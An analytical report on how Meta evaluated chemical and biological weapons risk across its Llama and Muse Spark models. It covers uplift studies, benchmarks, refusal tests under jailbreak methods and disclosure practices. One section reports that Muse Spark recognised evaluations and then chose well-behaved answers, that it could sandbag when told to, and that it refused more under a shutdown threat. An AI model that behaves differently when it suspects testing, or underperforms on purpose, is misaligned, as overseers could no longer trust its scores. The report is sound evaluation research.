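A model that only just meets the criteria could still answer one hazardous request in five in normal use and three in five under attack. If each attempt had an independent 60% chance of working, an attacker who made three attempts would get an answer about 94% of the time. The true figure is probably lower for any one question, because a model that refuses a question once is likely to refuse it again, but an attacker can rephrase the question or try another method. BioTIER does not measure whether the answers are correct, so some of them may be useless.

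*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) also uses a minimum refusal rate of 80%, on two other tests, but combines it with measures of hazardous biology knowledge. Most models in that study crossed the resulting warning line. Combining the two makes sense because refusals matter more when a model could otherwise provide dangerous information.

### Version 1.1 and the latest framework

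The 2025 definitions come from a document dated February 3, 2025 and labeled "Version 1.1", although Meta calls it the first iteration in the text. The change log that Meta published in 2026 has a single entry for that date, "Initial version", and does not mention a version 1.1. Meta may have made a minor correction on the day of publication, but the log does not show whether it changed anything about chemical and biological risks.

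Meta has since moved to a third set of rules. When it released Muse Spark Open on October 15, 2026, Meta said it had evaluated the model under the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework and that the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". In the April version, a model that meets the high or critical threshold is dangerous, so Meta presumably means that Muse Spark Open's risk was low enough. The announcement does not define the chemical and biological outcomes, name the test of contribution or describe the baseline, so it does not show what, if anything, changed in this domain. Meta promised in April to justify every later update in the change log, so an explanation should appear there.

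### Other developers' biological thresholds

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each set a threshold for roughly the same danger as Meta's CB 1. Anterola and colleagues collected the wording of these thresholds as of July 2026.

| Developer | Who receives the help | How much help | What it leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with basic technical backgrounds | "Significantly help" | Chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
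| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | "Uplift" in reference scenarios | Additional expected harm on a severe scale |
| OpenAI | Novices | "Meaningful" help beyond the tools available in 2021 | Known biological or chemical threats |
| Meta (April 2026) | Actors with low or moderate skill | "Substantially contribute" | Known medium-impact biological or chemical weapons |

The clearest difference is that OpenAI uses a fixed baseline. In the earlier example, OpenAI would compare Meta's new model with what novices could do in 2021, so the baseline would exclude the rival's model and the success rate would double. OpenAI might well rate such a model High, while Meta could have rated it moderate under its 2025 rules.

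The companies also handle uncertainty differently. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High without definitive evidence that it had crossed the threshold, and Anthropic took the same precaution with Claude Opus 4. Meta provisionally treats a model that does well on simple hacking tests as high risk until it finishes harder ones, but it gives no such rule for chemical and biological weapons. This makes it easier for an inconclusive uplift study to count in a model's favour.

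None of the four tests is precise. Anthropic has written that it is hard to be confident whether a model passes its lower threshold. It also concedes that many models already meet its higher threshold, for help with new weapons, if the wording is read literally. "Material factor" has the same weakness, since a good textbook could be a material factor in an attack. Anterola and colleagues tried to replace such wording with a common limit on expected harm, but found too little evidence about biological attacks to set one. Most existing tests measure knowledge from the early stages of an attack, and no agreed way exists to test AI's contribution to the later stages, where the potential consequences are greatest.

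## The tests that followed the uplift study, from Llama 4 to Muse Spark

Meta's 2025 framework listed uplift studies among the tests the company could run on a new model, but its documents on the models from Llama 3.2 to Muse Spark 1.1 describe no new uplift study for chemical or biological weapons. Meta instead relied on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that testers give directly to a model. The benchmark results led Meta to a more worrying conclusion about Muse Spark in 2026 than the human uplift study had about Llama 3.1 in 2024.

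### Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4

Meta released Llama 3.2 in September 2024, two months after it published the uplift result. In its card for the smallest text versions, *Llama 3.2 1B*, Meta relied on the earlier study, reasoning that these models are less capable and derived from Llama 3.1. That is a fair inference if the first result was sound, because a 1-billion-parameter model is unlikely to help anyone whom a 405-billion-parameter model could not. Meta ran some targeted tests on the versions that can read images and thought this ability was unlikely to have made them better at science.

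That December, Meta released a 70-billion-parameter model whose card, *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct*, also refers back to uplift testing of the Llama 3 family. Microsoft's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct NIM microservice* includes Meta's description of its red teaming, which mentions early work with specialists in critical risk areas but no new experiment.

Llama 4, released in April 2025, was a new generation, so Meta could not simply apply the uplift study's result to it. The Llama 4 card, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, lists CBRNE as one of three critical risk areas that received extra attention. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) found that Meta had reported red teaming and targeted tests designed by experts, but had given no details or scores.

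Some scores for Maverick, a Llama 4 model, came out later because Meta used it as a comparison when testing newer models. Maverick outscored human experts on three tests of laboratory troubleshooting, by 41% to 33% in molecular biology, 26% to 22% in virology and 45% to 31% on dangerous human pathogens. Meta may not have had these results when it released the weights, but they suggest that Llama 4 needed closer examination than its model card describes.

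Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives a fuller account of how the company used benchmarks under its 2025 framework. Code World Model is an open-weight programming model with 32 billion parameters. Meta compared it with Llama 4 Maverick, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder. It scored about as well as human experts on the three troubleshooting tests and generally at or below the level of the other open models. Meta concluded that the release was unlikely to add meaningfully to existing risk, and rated the model as moderate risk.

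One of Meta's earlier models therefore helped set the baseline for a later one. Leaving Maverick out would probably not have changed the rating, since gpt-oss-120b also scored higher than Code World Model on all three troubleshooting tests. A bigger weakness is that Meta did not retrain the model to find out what it could do after someone else modified it. Meta assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, but such a user can download a copy that an expert has already modified. Meta said it intended to test retrained versions of open models in future.

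### Muse Spark's knowledge and troubleshooting scores

Meta ran many more tests on Muse Spark. Those in the chemical and biological chapter of its April 2026 report progress from general scientific knowledge to tasks close to an actual attack. Meta tested the finished model where it could, and used a helpful-only version where refusals would have distorted the scores. It left any remaining refusals out of the calculations. This handling of refusals is a clear improvement on the Llama 3 study, whose results may have reflected the model's refusals as well as its knowledge.

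The knowledge test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology and 408 on chemistry, all about knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses. The three troubleshooting tests are harder. They cover practical problems in laboratory work, and a question can have several right answers, which makes guessing less useful. In another test, ProtocolQA, the model must identify which step of a published laboratory procedure someone has altered or removed. SeqQA covers routine analysis of DNA sequences, with software to help.

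| Test | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 88.4% | 88.7% | 90.1% | 85.9% | – |
| WMDP, chemistry | 85.6% | 81.0% | 85.6% | 77.1% | – |
| Molecular biology troubleshooting | 54.4% | 51.9% | 48.0% | 41.2% | 33% |
| Virology troubleshooting | 49.7% | 49.5% | 46.9% | 26.1% | 22% |
| Human pathogens | 55.7% | 63.0% | 64.3% | 44.9% | 31% |
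| ProtocolQA | 87.3% | 77.5% | 89.9% | 64.7% | – |
| SeqQA, with software | 97.3% | 96.5% | 93.7% | 75.5% | – |

WMDP no longer distinguishes well between models. Experts scored about 60% on a subset of the questions, every model in the table scores far above that, and Muse Spark beat Llama 4 Maverick by only 2.5 points in biology. The virology test separates the two models much better, with Muse Spark scoring almost twice as high as Maverick.

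Muse Spark and GPT-5.4 are effectively tied in virology. Their scores differ by 0.2 points, which is less than one question on the 101-question text version of the test. When Meta gave the same questions to Code World Model and its rivals, the margins of error were between 6 and 8 points either way. Muse Spark beat the experts by far too much for the difference to be noise, even though the experts could use the internet and answered questions in their own specialties.

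The ProtocolQA scores are harder to compare because models could decline to answer questions, and Meta counted only the ones they attempted. A model that skips the hardest questions can therefore outscore an equally capable model that attempts them all.

### Tasks with biology software

Question-based tests measure what a model can recall or work out in a single answer. In agentic tests, the model plans several steps and uses software to carry them out. Agentic tests are most relevant to skilled groups that might want to modify an organism, since a novice would have little use for a computer-designed protein.

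One set, ABC Bench, comes from SecureBio and has three tasks. Muse Spark scored 96.8% at designing pieces of DNA that fit together and 92.3% at writing instructions for a laboratory robot, roughly level with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The third task tests whether a model can get a DNA order past suppliers' safety checks, and a helpful-only version of Muse Spark scored 54.1%. Meta has no comparison for this task because the other companies' models mostly refused it.

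Meta built the second set, BioDesign Tools, with the AI company Faculty. Its five tasks cover pathogen-host interactions, protein design and genetic sequence analysis. Muse Spark averaged 46.2 out of 100, compared with 58.5 for GPT-5.4 and 59.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4 scored higher than Muse Spark on all five tasks, and on one sequence task Muse Spark got 60 while GPT-5.4 got 100 and Gemini 90. Given these scores, Meta's description of Muse Spark as level with or better than its peers on all but one task is generous.

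Meta interpreted the results so far as showing that several leading models have the core abilities someone would need to work with harmful biological agents. A university biology department would want a model with the same abilities. Meta also conceded that nobody knows what score on such a test would make a difference in the real world.

### The bottleneck tests

To test for misuse more directly, Meta and Faculty wrote 44 tasks about bottlenecks, the difficult steps that would otherwise stop or deter an attacker. Fifteen concern chemical threats, 16 biological threats, and 13 the practical side of an attack, such as planning and avoiding detection. The designers favoured steps that matter a lot to success, recur across different kinds of attack, and could plausibly be made easier by a language model. They also prioritised tasks that earlier models could not do, though not strictly.

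Because the material was sensitive, Meta ran the tests on an isolated group of computers. It could not send the questions to other companies' closed models, so it compared Muse Spark with three open-weight models, which it calls A, B and C. Model A is close to the best open model available. All four models refused many of the tasks at first, including the helpful-only Muse Spark, which still had some safety training that Meta could not remove. Meta used the same method on each model to get past the refusals.

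For each task, Meta took up to ten answers from each model and scored them against a rubric that experts had checked. An average score of at least 50% counted as "possibly enabling", and at least 70% as "likely enabling". The results below are the share of tasks on which a model averaged at least 50%.

| Type of task | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
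| Chemical threats | 66.7% (10 of 15) | 53.3% (8 of 15) | 0% (0 of 15) | 0% (0 of 13) |
| Biological threats | 50.0% (8 of 16) | 56.3% (9 of 16) | 25.0% (4 of 16) | 29.0% (4 of 14) |
| Operational execution | 92% (12 of 13) | 92% (12 of 13) | 62% (8 of 13) | 33% (2 of 6) |

Model C has fewer tasks because Meta dropped the ones the model kept refusing. Muse Spark's biological result is probably 50%, as Meta's table shows. Meta gives it as 53% in one place, but no whole number of tasks out of 16 comes to 53%.

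The gap between the stronger and weaker models is convincing, especially in chemistry, where B and C did not reach the mark on any task. The order of the top two is not convincing, because Muse Spark is two tasks ahead of model A in chemistry but one behind in biology. Several of the chemical tasks also differ only in the agent, so they provide less independent evidence than 15 unrelated tasks would.

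These scores could overstate the danger in three ways. The questions came from specialists, and Meta added wording that pushed the model towards a complete procedure, whereas a novice may not know what to ask. Experts had also listed critical failures, mistakes serious enough to ruin an answer, but they disagreed about how to define them, so Meta left them out of the results. An answer could therefore earn 70% of the points and still contain an error that makes it useless. Meta also used model A to score every answer, including model A's own. If model A gives higher scores to answers like its own, its results could be too high.

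There is also good reason to think the scores are too low. Unlike Llama 3 in the 2024 study, the models had no internet access, documents or other tools, and Meta therefore calls the results a lower bound. A real user could also tell the model that a step hadn't worked and ask for another suggestion.

A separate group of biological and chemical security consultants reviewed some of the tasks and Muse Spark's answers. Their feedback was consistent with the finding that the model could lower barriers for attackers if Meta did nothing to limit it. Their review is useful because it doesn't depend on a points list or an AI judge. However, the consultants judged written answers, as the experts in the Llama 3 study had judged written plans, and this time no control group had tried the tasks with a search engine.

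### Why Meta rated the model high risk

Considering all the tests together, Meta wrote that it could not rule out that Muse Spark would contribute substantially to one of its threat scenarios if released without safeguards. It therefore treated the model as high risk. Elsewhere in the report, Meta says the model demonstrated the capability to make such a contribution, which goes further than the evidence.

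Meta had effectively reversed the burden of proof since 2024, when an inconclusive result could count in favour of release. In 2026, it counted its uncertainty against the model. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* describes the same reasoning behind the company's precautions for Claude Opus 4.

The rating also helps to settle whether "substantially contribute" means compared with other AI models or compared with having no AI models. Open model A, which anyone can download, did about as well as Muse Spark on the bottlenecks, so a comparison with existing models could easily have produced a moderate rating. Meta instead gave most weight to Muse Spark's absolute performance and rated it high. Code World Model, which Meta assessed under the older framework, got a moderate rating mainly because other open models were as good or better.

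### How refusals brought the rating down

Meta then had to show that its safeguards reduced the risk to moderate or lower, so it tested the complete Meta AI service, including the filters around the model. The BioTIER refusal test has 501 requests about dangerous pathogens and toxins, research that someone could misuse, and knowledge relevant to a pandemic-scale attack. Meta also wrote its own test for chemical weapons and used the virology and pathogen questions that SecureBio had marked for public chatbots to refuse.

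| Share of requests refused | Meta AI | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioTIER | 98.0% | 74.7% | 95.4% | 61.5% |
| Chemical weapons | 99.4% | 88.4% | 97.6% | 96.6% |
| Virology questions | 86.7% | 8.6% | 47.6% | 2.2% |
| Human pathogen questions | 94.3% | 9.8% | 73.6% | 4.0% |

The last two rows show the safeguards' effect most clearly. The underlying model beats specialists at virology troubleshooting, but a Meta AI user who asks one of the 63 marked virology questions will usually get no answer. This also hinders legitimate virologists, and Meta says it may explore giving verified researchers special access.

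Refusal rates also stayed high when Meta rewrote the requests using five standard methods for getting around refusals. On BioTIER, Meta AI still refused 92.6% of requests under the most effective method. Muse Spark therefore easily passed the refusal criteria in Meta's framework.

The comparison with rivals favors Meta, because Meta tested its own consumer service but reached the rival models through business interfaces, which may have lighter filters than the companies' own chatbots. The five attacks were also fixed, whereas a determined person changes approach after each refusal. In a separate test on harmful requests in general, an automated attacker that adapted over several messages succeeded against Muse Spark 44.6% of the time. That test left out Meta AI's additional filters and did not focus on weapons, so it does not contradict the BioTIER result. But its attacker was more realistic,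 and Meta had not yet run a similar test for chemical and biological requests.

Meta's other safeguards include detecting and deterring people who repeatedly try to misuse the service, and monitoring what users ask over long periods. These could stop someone who gets a few answers past the filters. Meta does not describe them in detail because doing so might help people evade them, so the refusal scores are the only part of its case that outsiders can assess.

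The lower rating applies to Muse Spark inside Meta AI. Meta did not test whether someone could retrain the model to remove its refusals, because users of the service had no access to the weights.

### What benchmarks and human studies each measure

None of Meta's reports on Muse Spark, Muse Spark Contemplating or Muse Spark 1.1 describes a human study of chemical or biological uplift. People wrote questions, set the expert scores and reviewed answers, but the tests did not compare people using the model with a control group doing the same task without it.

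Meta had practical reasons to prefer benchmarks. It can give the same questions to every version of a model during training, and to a rival's model, without recruiting participants. Benchmarks are also sensitive. Scores on the virology test clearly separate Muse Spark from Llama 4 Maverick, whereas a small planning study could miss a real improvement. Because the model answers the questions itself, the result does not depend on whether participants were tired or had used a chatbot before.

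It also leaves out the person the threat scenario is about. If Dana and Luis from the planning exercise had Muse Spark, they would have to realise that a step was likely to go wrong, describe the problem well enough to get a useful answer, and then do the work. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) asks whether companies' tests measure a model's potential to help amateurs make biological weapons. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial gives some reason to doubt that they do, since models that did well on written tests did not make novices more likely to complete the core tasks.

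Brent and McKelvey worry about the opposite mistake, in which inadequate benchmarks could make a dangerous model look safe. This can happen when a test is too easy to reveal differences, or when it covers only the parts of the work that are simple to put into questions. Meta dropped bottlenecks it could not turn into a workable test in the time available, and there is no reason to think those were the least important.

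Benchmarks are most useful for ruling out serious risk from a weak model. If a model can't answer questions that any helper would need to answer, it is unlikely to help a novice much, and there is little point in recruiting hundreds of people to confirm this. A human study would add the most when a model scores high, because a high score shows that the model has the knowledge but not whether its users can apply it.

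Meta could have run such a study on Muse Spark after the benchmark results. A large study that found little uplift might have justified a lower rating, but a small one would probably have found nothing significant, as in the worked example, and Meta might have been tempted to treat that as reassurance. Meta avoided both the expense and the temptation by assuming the worst and adding safeguards. This seems the better choice for a model that it runs on its own servers. The drawback is that nobody knows how much Muse Spark would help a novice, and so how much harm the safeguards have to prevent.

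### Muse Spark Contemplating and Muse Spark 1.1

In June 2026, Meta added a version of Muse Spark that spends longer on each problem and coordinates several AI agents. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) covers a smaller set of tests, chosen for a chat service in which users cannot give the model tools. A month later, Meta released Muse Spark 1.1, which it also offered to outside developers, who could connect it to their own software.

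| | Muse Spark (April) | Contemplating (June) | Muse Spark 1.1 (July) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 49.7% | 51.9% | 52.0% |
| Molecular biology troubleshooting | 54.4% | 52.0% | 53.2% |
| Human pathogens | 55.7% | 60.9% | 61.9% |
| ProtocolQA | 87.3% | 93.7% | 88.0% |
| Getting past DNA order checks | 54.1% | Not reported | 63.2% |
| Bottleneck tests | Reported | Not reported | Not reported |
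| BioTIER requests refused | 98.0% | 95.4% | 97.7% |
| Risk before safeguards | High | High | High |
| Risk after safeguards | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |

Meta describes Contemplating as consistently better than the original, although its molecular biology score fell slightly. The largest gain was in finding errors in laboratory procedures, a task where extra thinking time should help. Meta thought the improvement was too small to change the risk. The share of harmful BioTIER requests that got through rose from 2.0% to 4.6%, still far below the limit in Meta's framework.

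Unfortunately, Meta did not report new bottleneck results for Contemplating. The bottleneck tests are the closest to misuse, and running a few of them might have shown what longer reasoning adds. Meta was already treating the model as high risk, so another high score would not have changed the label, but it could have shown whether the safeguards had to block more.

The missing results matter more for Muse Spark 1.1. In April, Meta had called its bottleneck scores a lower bound because the models had no tools, and it expected the biology software tasks to matter most when users could reach the model through a programming interface. Muse Spark 1.1 gave developers both tools and a programming interface. Its average on BioDesign Tools rose to 55.2, but the size of the improvement is unclear because the original model's score is 39.2 in the July report and 46.2 in the April report. Meta may have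 rerun the test or changed the scoring.

Meta had also put off a full assessment of CB 3, the outcome in which skilled groups develop new biological weapons, until a later deployment required it. Offering the model with tools to developers appears to be such a deployment. In July, however, Meta confirmed the high rating only for CB 1 and CB 2 and gave no separate finding for CB 3. It added safeguards for the programming interface, and Muse Spark 1.1 refused 96.8% of BioTIER requests under the standard attacks.

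### Whether the model recognised the tests

All of these results depend on the model behaving in a test as it would for a real user. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that Muse Spark recognised Apollo's tests more often than any model the organisation had examined before. The model sometimes named Apollo in its reasoning, or noted that a scenario looked like an alignment test, and then chose the well-behaved option.

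Apollo tested the model's conduct, not its knowledge of biology, and Meta found much less suspicion in the chemical and biological tests. Meta used a classifier to search the model's written reasoning for signs of suspicion. The highest share of flagged answers was 2.1%, on WMDP chemistry. The classifier flagged 38 answers across all the chemical and biological tests, and the suspicion seemed to affect what the model did in only about two of them.

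Meta also looked for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Muse Spark could do this on biology questions if Meta told it to, but an automated monitor that read its reasoning caught it more than 90% of the time. Meta found no good evidence that the model sandbagged without being told to, and its scores were in line with those of similar models. Meta admits that a sufficiently sophisticated model could keep its scores believable and its suspicions out of its written reasoning. The capability scores would then be too low, but that would matter less than for a model rated moderate risk, because Meta had already rated Muse Spark high risk.

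Test awareness is a bigger concern for the refusal scores, because the lower rating after safeguards depends on them. When Meta threatened Muse Spark Contemplating with shutdown, the model refused significantly more questions, while its accuracy on the rest stayed about the same. If a model also refuses more when it suspects a test, a score like 98.0% could overstate how often it refuses real users. Meta's classifier found no sign of suspicion in Muse Spark's BioTIER answers, which is reassuring as far as the model's written reasoning can be trusted.

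## What Meta disclosed and how outside reviewers judged it

Meta disclosed far more in 2026 than in 2024, though most of the new detail concerns a model that people outside the company could not download. It published Muse Spark's refusal scores, so readers can dispute them. For most of the Llama models, it released the weights but no chemical or biological test scores.

### Release by release

| Release | Method and sample | Results | Outside experts | When Meta published |
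|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, April 2024 | Uplift test, no method or sample size | None | Unnamed | At launch |
| Llama 3.1, July 2024 | Planning study in outline, no sample size | "No significant uplift", no figures | Unnamed | At launch |
| Llama 3.2 and 3.3, late 2024 | Referred back to the earlier study | No new figures | No new ones named | At launch |
| Llama 4, April 2025 | Red teaming and expert-designed tests, no details | None | Unnamed | At launch |
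| Muse Spark, April 8, 2026 | Benchmarks, 44 bottleneck tasks and refusal tests, with most question counts | Scores for the model and several rivals | Deloitte, Faculty, Frontier Design and SecureBio | Report dated April 28 |
| Muse Spark Contemplating, June 2026 | A smaller set of the same tests | Scores | Used SecureBio's tests | Report dated June 3 |
| Muse Spark 1.1, July 9, 2026 | Most of the same tests, without the bottleneck tasks | Scores | Used SecureBio's tests | Report dated July 9 |
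| Muse Spark Open, October 15, 2026 | Tests under Meta's newest framework | "Met the thresholds", with detailed results in a model card | None named in the announcement | Model card at launch, full report promised "soon" |

Meta's disclosure changed most between Llama 4 and Muse Spark. For Muse Spark, Meta explained what each test measured, how it dealt with refusals and which results it had left out. It also calculated 95% confidence intervals, which the 2024 study lacks, by randomly resampling its results 1,000 times and checking how much the score varied.

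Publishing more also lets readers find mistakes. The Muse Spark report's summary table gives BioTIER refusal rates of 75.4% for GPT-5.4 and 59.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but a later chart gives 74.7% and 61.5%. The differences are too small to matter, since Meta AI comes first either way. But if Meta made a serious error in its 2024 analysis, nobody outside the company could have noticed it.

The closed model got the fullest report, which is awkward because mistakes about open models are harder to correct. Some open models did get more disclosure than Llama 4. Code World Model came with a fairly detailed report, and the model card for *Muse Glimmer 30B* at least rates its chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower.

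### Reports that arrive after the model

In its April 2026 framework, Meta promised a preparedness report for every frontier release, open or closed. It promised each report "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", which could mean the same day or the same month. It also promised to update a report promptly if something changed the risk, such as a move from a closed service to an open release.

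Meta seems to have published its report on Muse Spark in the same month it released the model. It announced the model on April 8 in *Introducing Muse Spark*, and the report is dated April 28. In another post on launch day, Meta described the report as if it were already available, so there may have been an earlier version. If there wasn't, people used the model for 20 days with only Meta's own summary of its safety.

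Before the full launch, Meta gave early versions of Muse Spark to a small percentage of its users, after running preliminary tests and switching on its chemical and biological safeguards. This is a sensible way to find problems. The framework says preparedness reports will document what Meta learns from such trials, but the Muse Spark report describes only the precautions and leaves incidents and monitoring results to reports on future models.

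Meta was quicker with Muse Spark 1.1, whose evaluation report has the same date as the launch post, *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*. For the next release, Muse Spark Open, Meta published a model card with detailed results on launch day and promised a full evaluation report "soon". That report did not appear to have been published by early December, more than seven weeks later.

The model card is a clear improvement on what Meta offered with Llama 4. Ideally, though, Meta would publish a full report before releasing an open model, even if only a couple of weeks before, because that is when criticism is most useful. The report should also give Meta's risk rating for the model before safeguards, since some users will remove them and the announcement gives only the final verdict.

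Meta assessed Muse Spark Open under a newer framework, so it is unclear whether the April promises still apply in the same form. Read literally, though, the April framework called for a prompt update in this situation.

### Outside help and outside findings

Four outside organisations worked with Meta on Muse Spark's chemical and biological tests: Faculty, Frontier Design, SecureBio and the consultancy Deloitte. Meta says they helped model threats, design tests and interpret results. Readers can now see who these experts are and judge them, which they couldn't do in 2024. But Meta sums up the consultants' review of its bottleneck tests in a single sentence.

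SecureBio's work for OpenAI is a useful comparison because SecureBio published the findings itself. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the organisation gives a timetable of its work:

- October 26: SecureBio received access to the model.
- October 30: it sent OpenAI preliminary findings.
- November 6: OpenAI supplied updated versions.
- November 13: SecureBio delivered its final report.
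- November 17: OpenAI released the model.
- December 2: SecureBio published a summary.

SecureBio tested several versions, including one without biological safeguards and one with all the safeguards a normal user would face. An early version without the outer filters rarely refused requests for help getting around the safety checks on DNA orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request. Versions with the full safeguards had refused all along, so the flaw might never have affected a customer, but it meant OpenAI had been relying on one layer of defence when it should have had two.

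An outside tester's own report can include an embarrassing finding that a company might prefer to summarise as "we made improvements". Outside reports aren't necessarily published faster, since SecureBio's summary came out 15 days after the launch. The testing was also quick, with less than three weeks between first access and the final report. Still, Meta already works with SecureBio and could ask it to publish a similar assessment of Meta's next open model.

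### Which details are dangerous

Meta has a good reason to keep some of its testing secret. Its bottleneck tests measure whether a model can help with a difficult step in an attack, so each test has to identify such a step and its scoring guide has to describe a good answer. Anyone with a few dozen tests and their scoring guides would have a list of the obstacles an attacker faces and some idea of how to overcome them. Meta therefore let only authorised staff use the computers that ran these tests.

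Another reason to keep tests private, unrelated to weapons, is that models can recognise public ones. In Meta's checks, 19.8% of Muse Spark's samples from public benchmarks included a suspicion that it was being tested, compared with 2.0% from internal ones. If Meta published a test in full, it might soon stop measuring how the model behaves with real users.

But neither reason covers everything Meta has left out.

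| Detail | Danger in publishing it | What Meta did |
|---|---|---|
| Attack-related questions, scoring guides and answers | High | Withheld them |
| Exact workings of the safeguards | Moderate, because people could plan around them | Described them in general terms |
| Names of the open models in the bottleneck tests | Some, because an attacker could choose the most helpful one | Called them A, B and C |
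| Scores for each stage of an attack | Low | Published them in 2026 |
| Number of participants, teams and scoring experts | None | Left them out in 2024 |

Whether to name the models is a close call. Without the names, readers can't check Meta's statement that model A is near the best open model available, and that comparison affects how they interpret Muse Spark's scores. But naming them would mean publishing an unpleasant ranking of free models by how well they help with attacks.

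Meta has since published the share of tasks that Muse Spark could help with at each stage of a chemical or biological attack. If that was safe to publish, it is hard to see how disclosing the number of participants or teams in a 2024 experiment could be dangerous.

Under the April framework, Meta may redact information to protect trade secrets or "as appropriate under law", and will explain its reasons as far as it safely can. A sample size doesn't seem to fit either category. The framework came out almost two years after the study, so Meta didn't break a promise by leaving the figures out. It could still publish them in a short addendum.

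Even under its new promises, Meta might not report those figures for a future human study. It commits to "sufficient methodological detail" for open-source benchmarks, which outsiders can usually look up themselves. For other tests, it promises to describe its methods in line with best practice, including the time and resources it spent. That should cover the number of participants, but Meta could easily read it more narrowly.

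Some material is too sensitive to publish but safe to share with trusted people. SecureBio supplies the BioTIER questions on request, so researchers can repeat that refusal test without the questions becoming public. Meta could share its bottleneck tasks in the same way, perhaps through a government institute with secure computers.

### Whether open weights let anyone check

Meta also argues that releasing a model's weights is a form of disclosure, because other people can then inspect the model and assess its capabilities for themselves.

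This is partly true, and outsiders have done it. FAR.AI measured how much dangerous capability Llama 3's refusals hide, and Reflection ran BioTIER on Muse Glimmer. Researchers can also test retrained copies of Muse Spark Open, which Meta did not do with the original Muse Spark. PyTorch has software for retraining the model, either on example answers or through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results. A university group with enough computing power could remove the refusals, repeat the virology test and publish the score.

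The drawback is that researchers and attackers get the weights at the same time. If the university group finds something alarming a month later, the finding might help governments prepare, but it comes too late to affect the release. Giving the weights to a few trusted groups beforehand would keep most of the benefit of outside scrutiny while the findings could still influence the release decision.

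Outsiders can run public benchmarks and ask SecureBio for BioTIER, but they also lack Meta's bottleneck tasks, which were central to the decision to rate Muse Spark as high risk. If a group wrote its own tasks and got a different score, nobody could tell whether the difference came from the model or the questions.

The argument is weakest for the 2024 human study. Llama 3.1 should score nearly the same on the same benchmark questions today as it did in 2024, because its weights haven't changed. The human study also depended on particular teams, scenarios and experts, which can't be recovered from the weights. Researchers could recruit new pairs and give half of them Llama 3.1, but participants in 2026 have had two more years to get used to chatbots, and a control team's web search may well return an answer written by AI.

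This new study would be useful in its own right, but only Meta can say what happened in the original one. If the new study found a clear uplift, Meta could reasonably reply that the conditions were different. If it found none, readers still wouldn't know how many teams took part in the original.

### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

The most detailed recent rating of Meta is in the *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. An independent panel graded nine companies in six areas, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

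| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ |

Meta came fourth, well behind the top three and well ahead of the Chinese developer Z.ai, which scored 0.88. Its best grade was for its safety framework, which it had rewritten three months earlier. Six of the nine companies, including Meta, got an F for existential safety, so that grade does little to distinguish Meta from the others.

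Meta got a D+ for both risk assessment and information sharing, the most relevant grades here, even though it had published a long report on Muse Spark. The index covers all of a company's safety work, including many subjects unrelated to weapons, so the D+ for information sharing is not a verdict on the report's chemical and biological chapter. The panel also could not consider Muse Spark Open, which came out three months later.

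The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) ranked Meta fifth of seven companies, with a D and a score of 1.06. Meta got another D that winter, when Cumming (2025), announcing the results for the institute, noted incremental improvements in risk assessment across the industry. Meta then rose from sixth place to fourth, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

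The rise in rank makes Meta's improvement look larger than it was. One company Meta overtook, xAI, fell from fourth to seventh. xAI had ranked fourth in summer 2025 with a score of 1.23, only slightly below Meta's score a year later. The institute also changed the number of indicators in several areas, so small differences between editions may not mean much. Even so, Axios reports that large AI companies weakened important safety commitments over this period, and Meta's grade rose while several others fell.

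### Reviews of the reasoning

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks AI companies' safety practices, examined whether the test results reported by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic supported the companies' conclusions. His main complaint was that the models often seemed to perform well on the tests, especially those for biological threats, but the companies judged them safe without explaining why. He also thought the companies' testing failed to bring out the models' full abilities, and that they shared too little for outsiders to tell by how much.

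Stein-Perlman was not writing about Meta, but his test is easy to apply to it. The Llama 3.1 paper connects its result to its conclusion, since a model that gives no uplift adds no risk, but readers can't check the result. With Muse Spark, Meta published strong scores and drew the natural conclusion that the model might be dangerous. On this point the Muse Spark report is better than the reports he criticised.

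A follow-up, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, distinguishes between showing that a model lacks dangerous abilities and showing that it is safe even if it has them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had by then moved to the second argument for biology. It points out that this argument requires a company to stop extremists both from misusing the model through its online service and from obtaining the weights.

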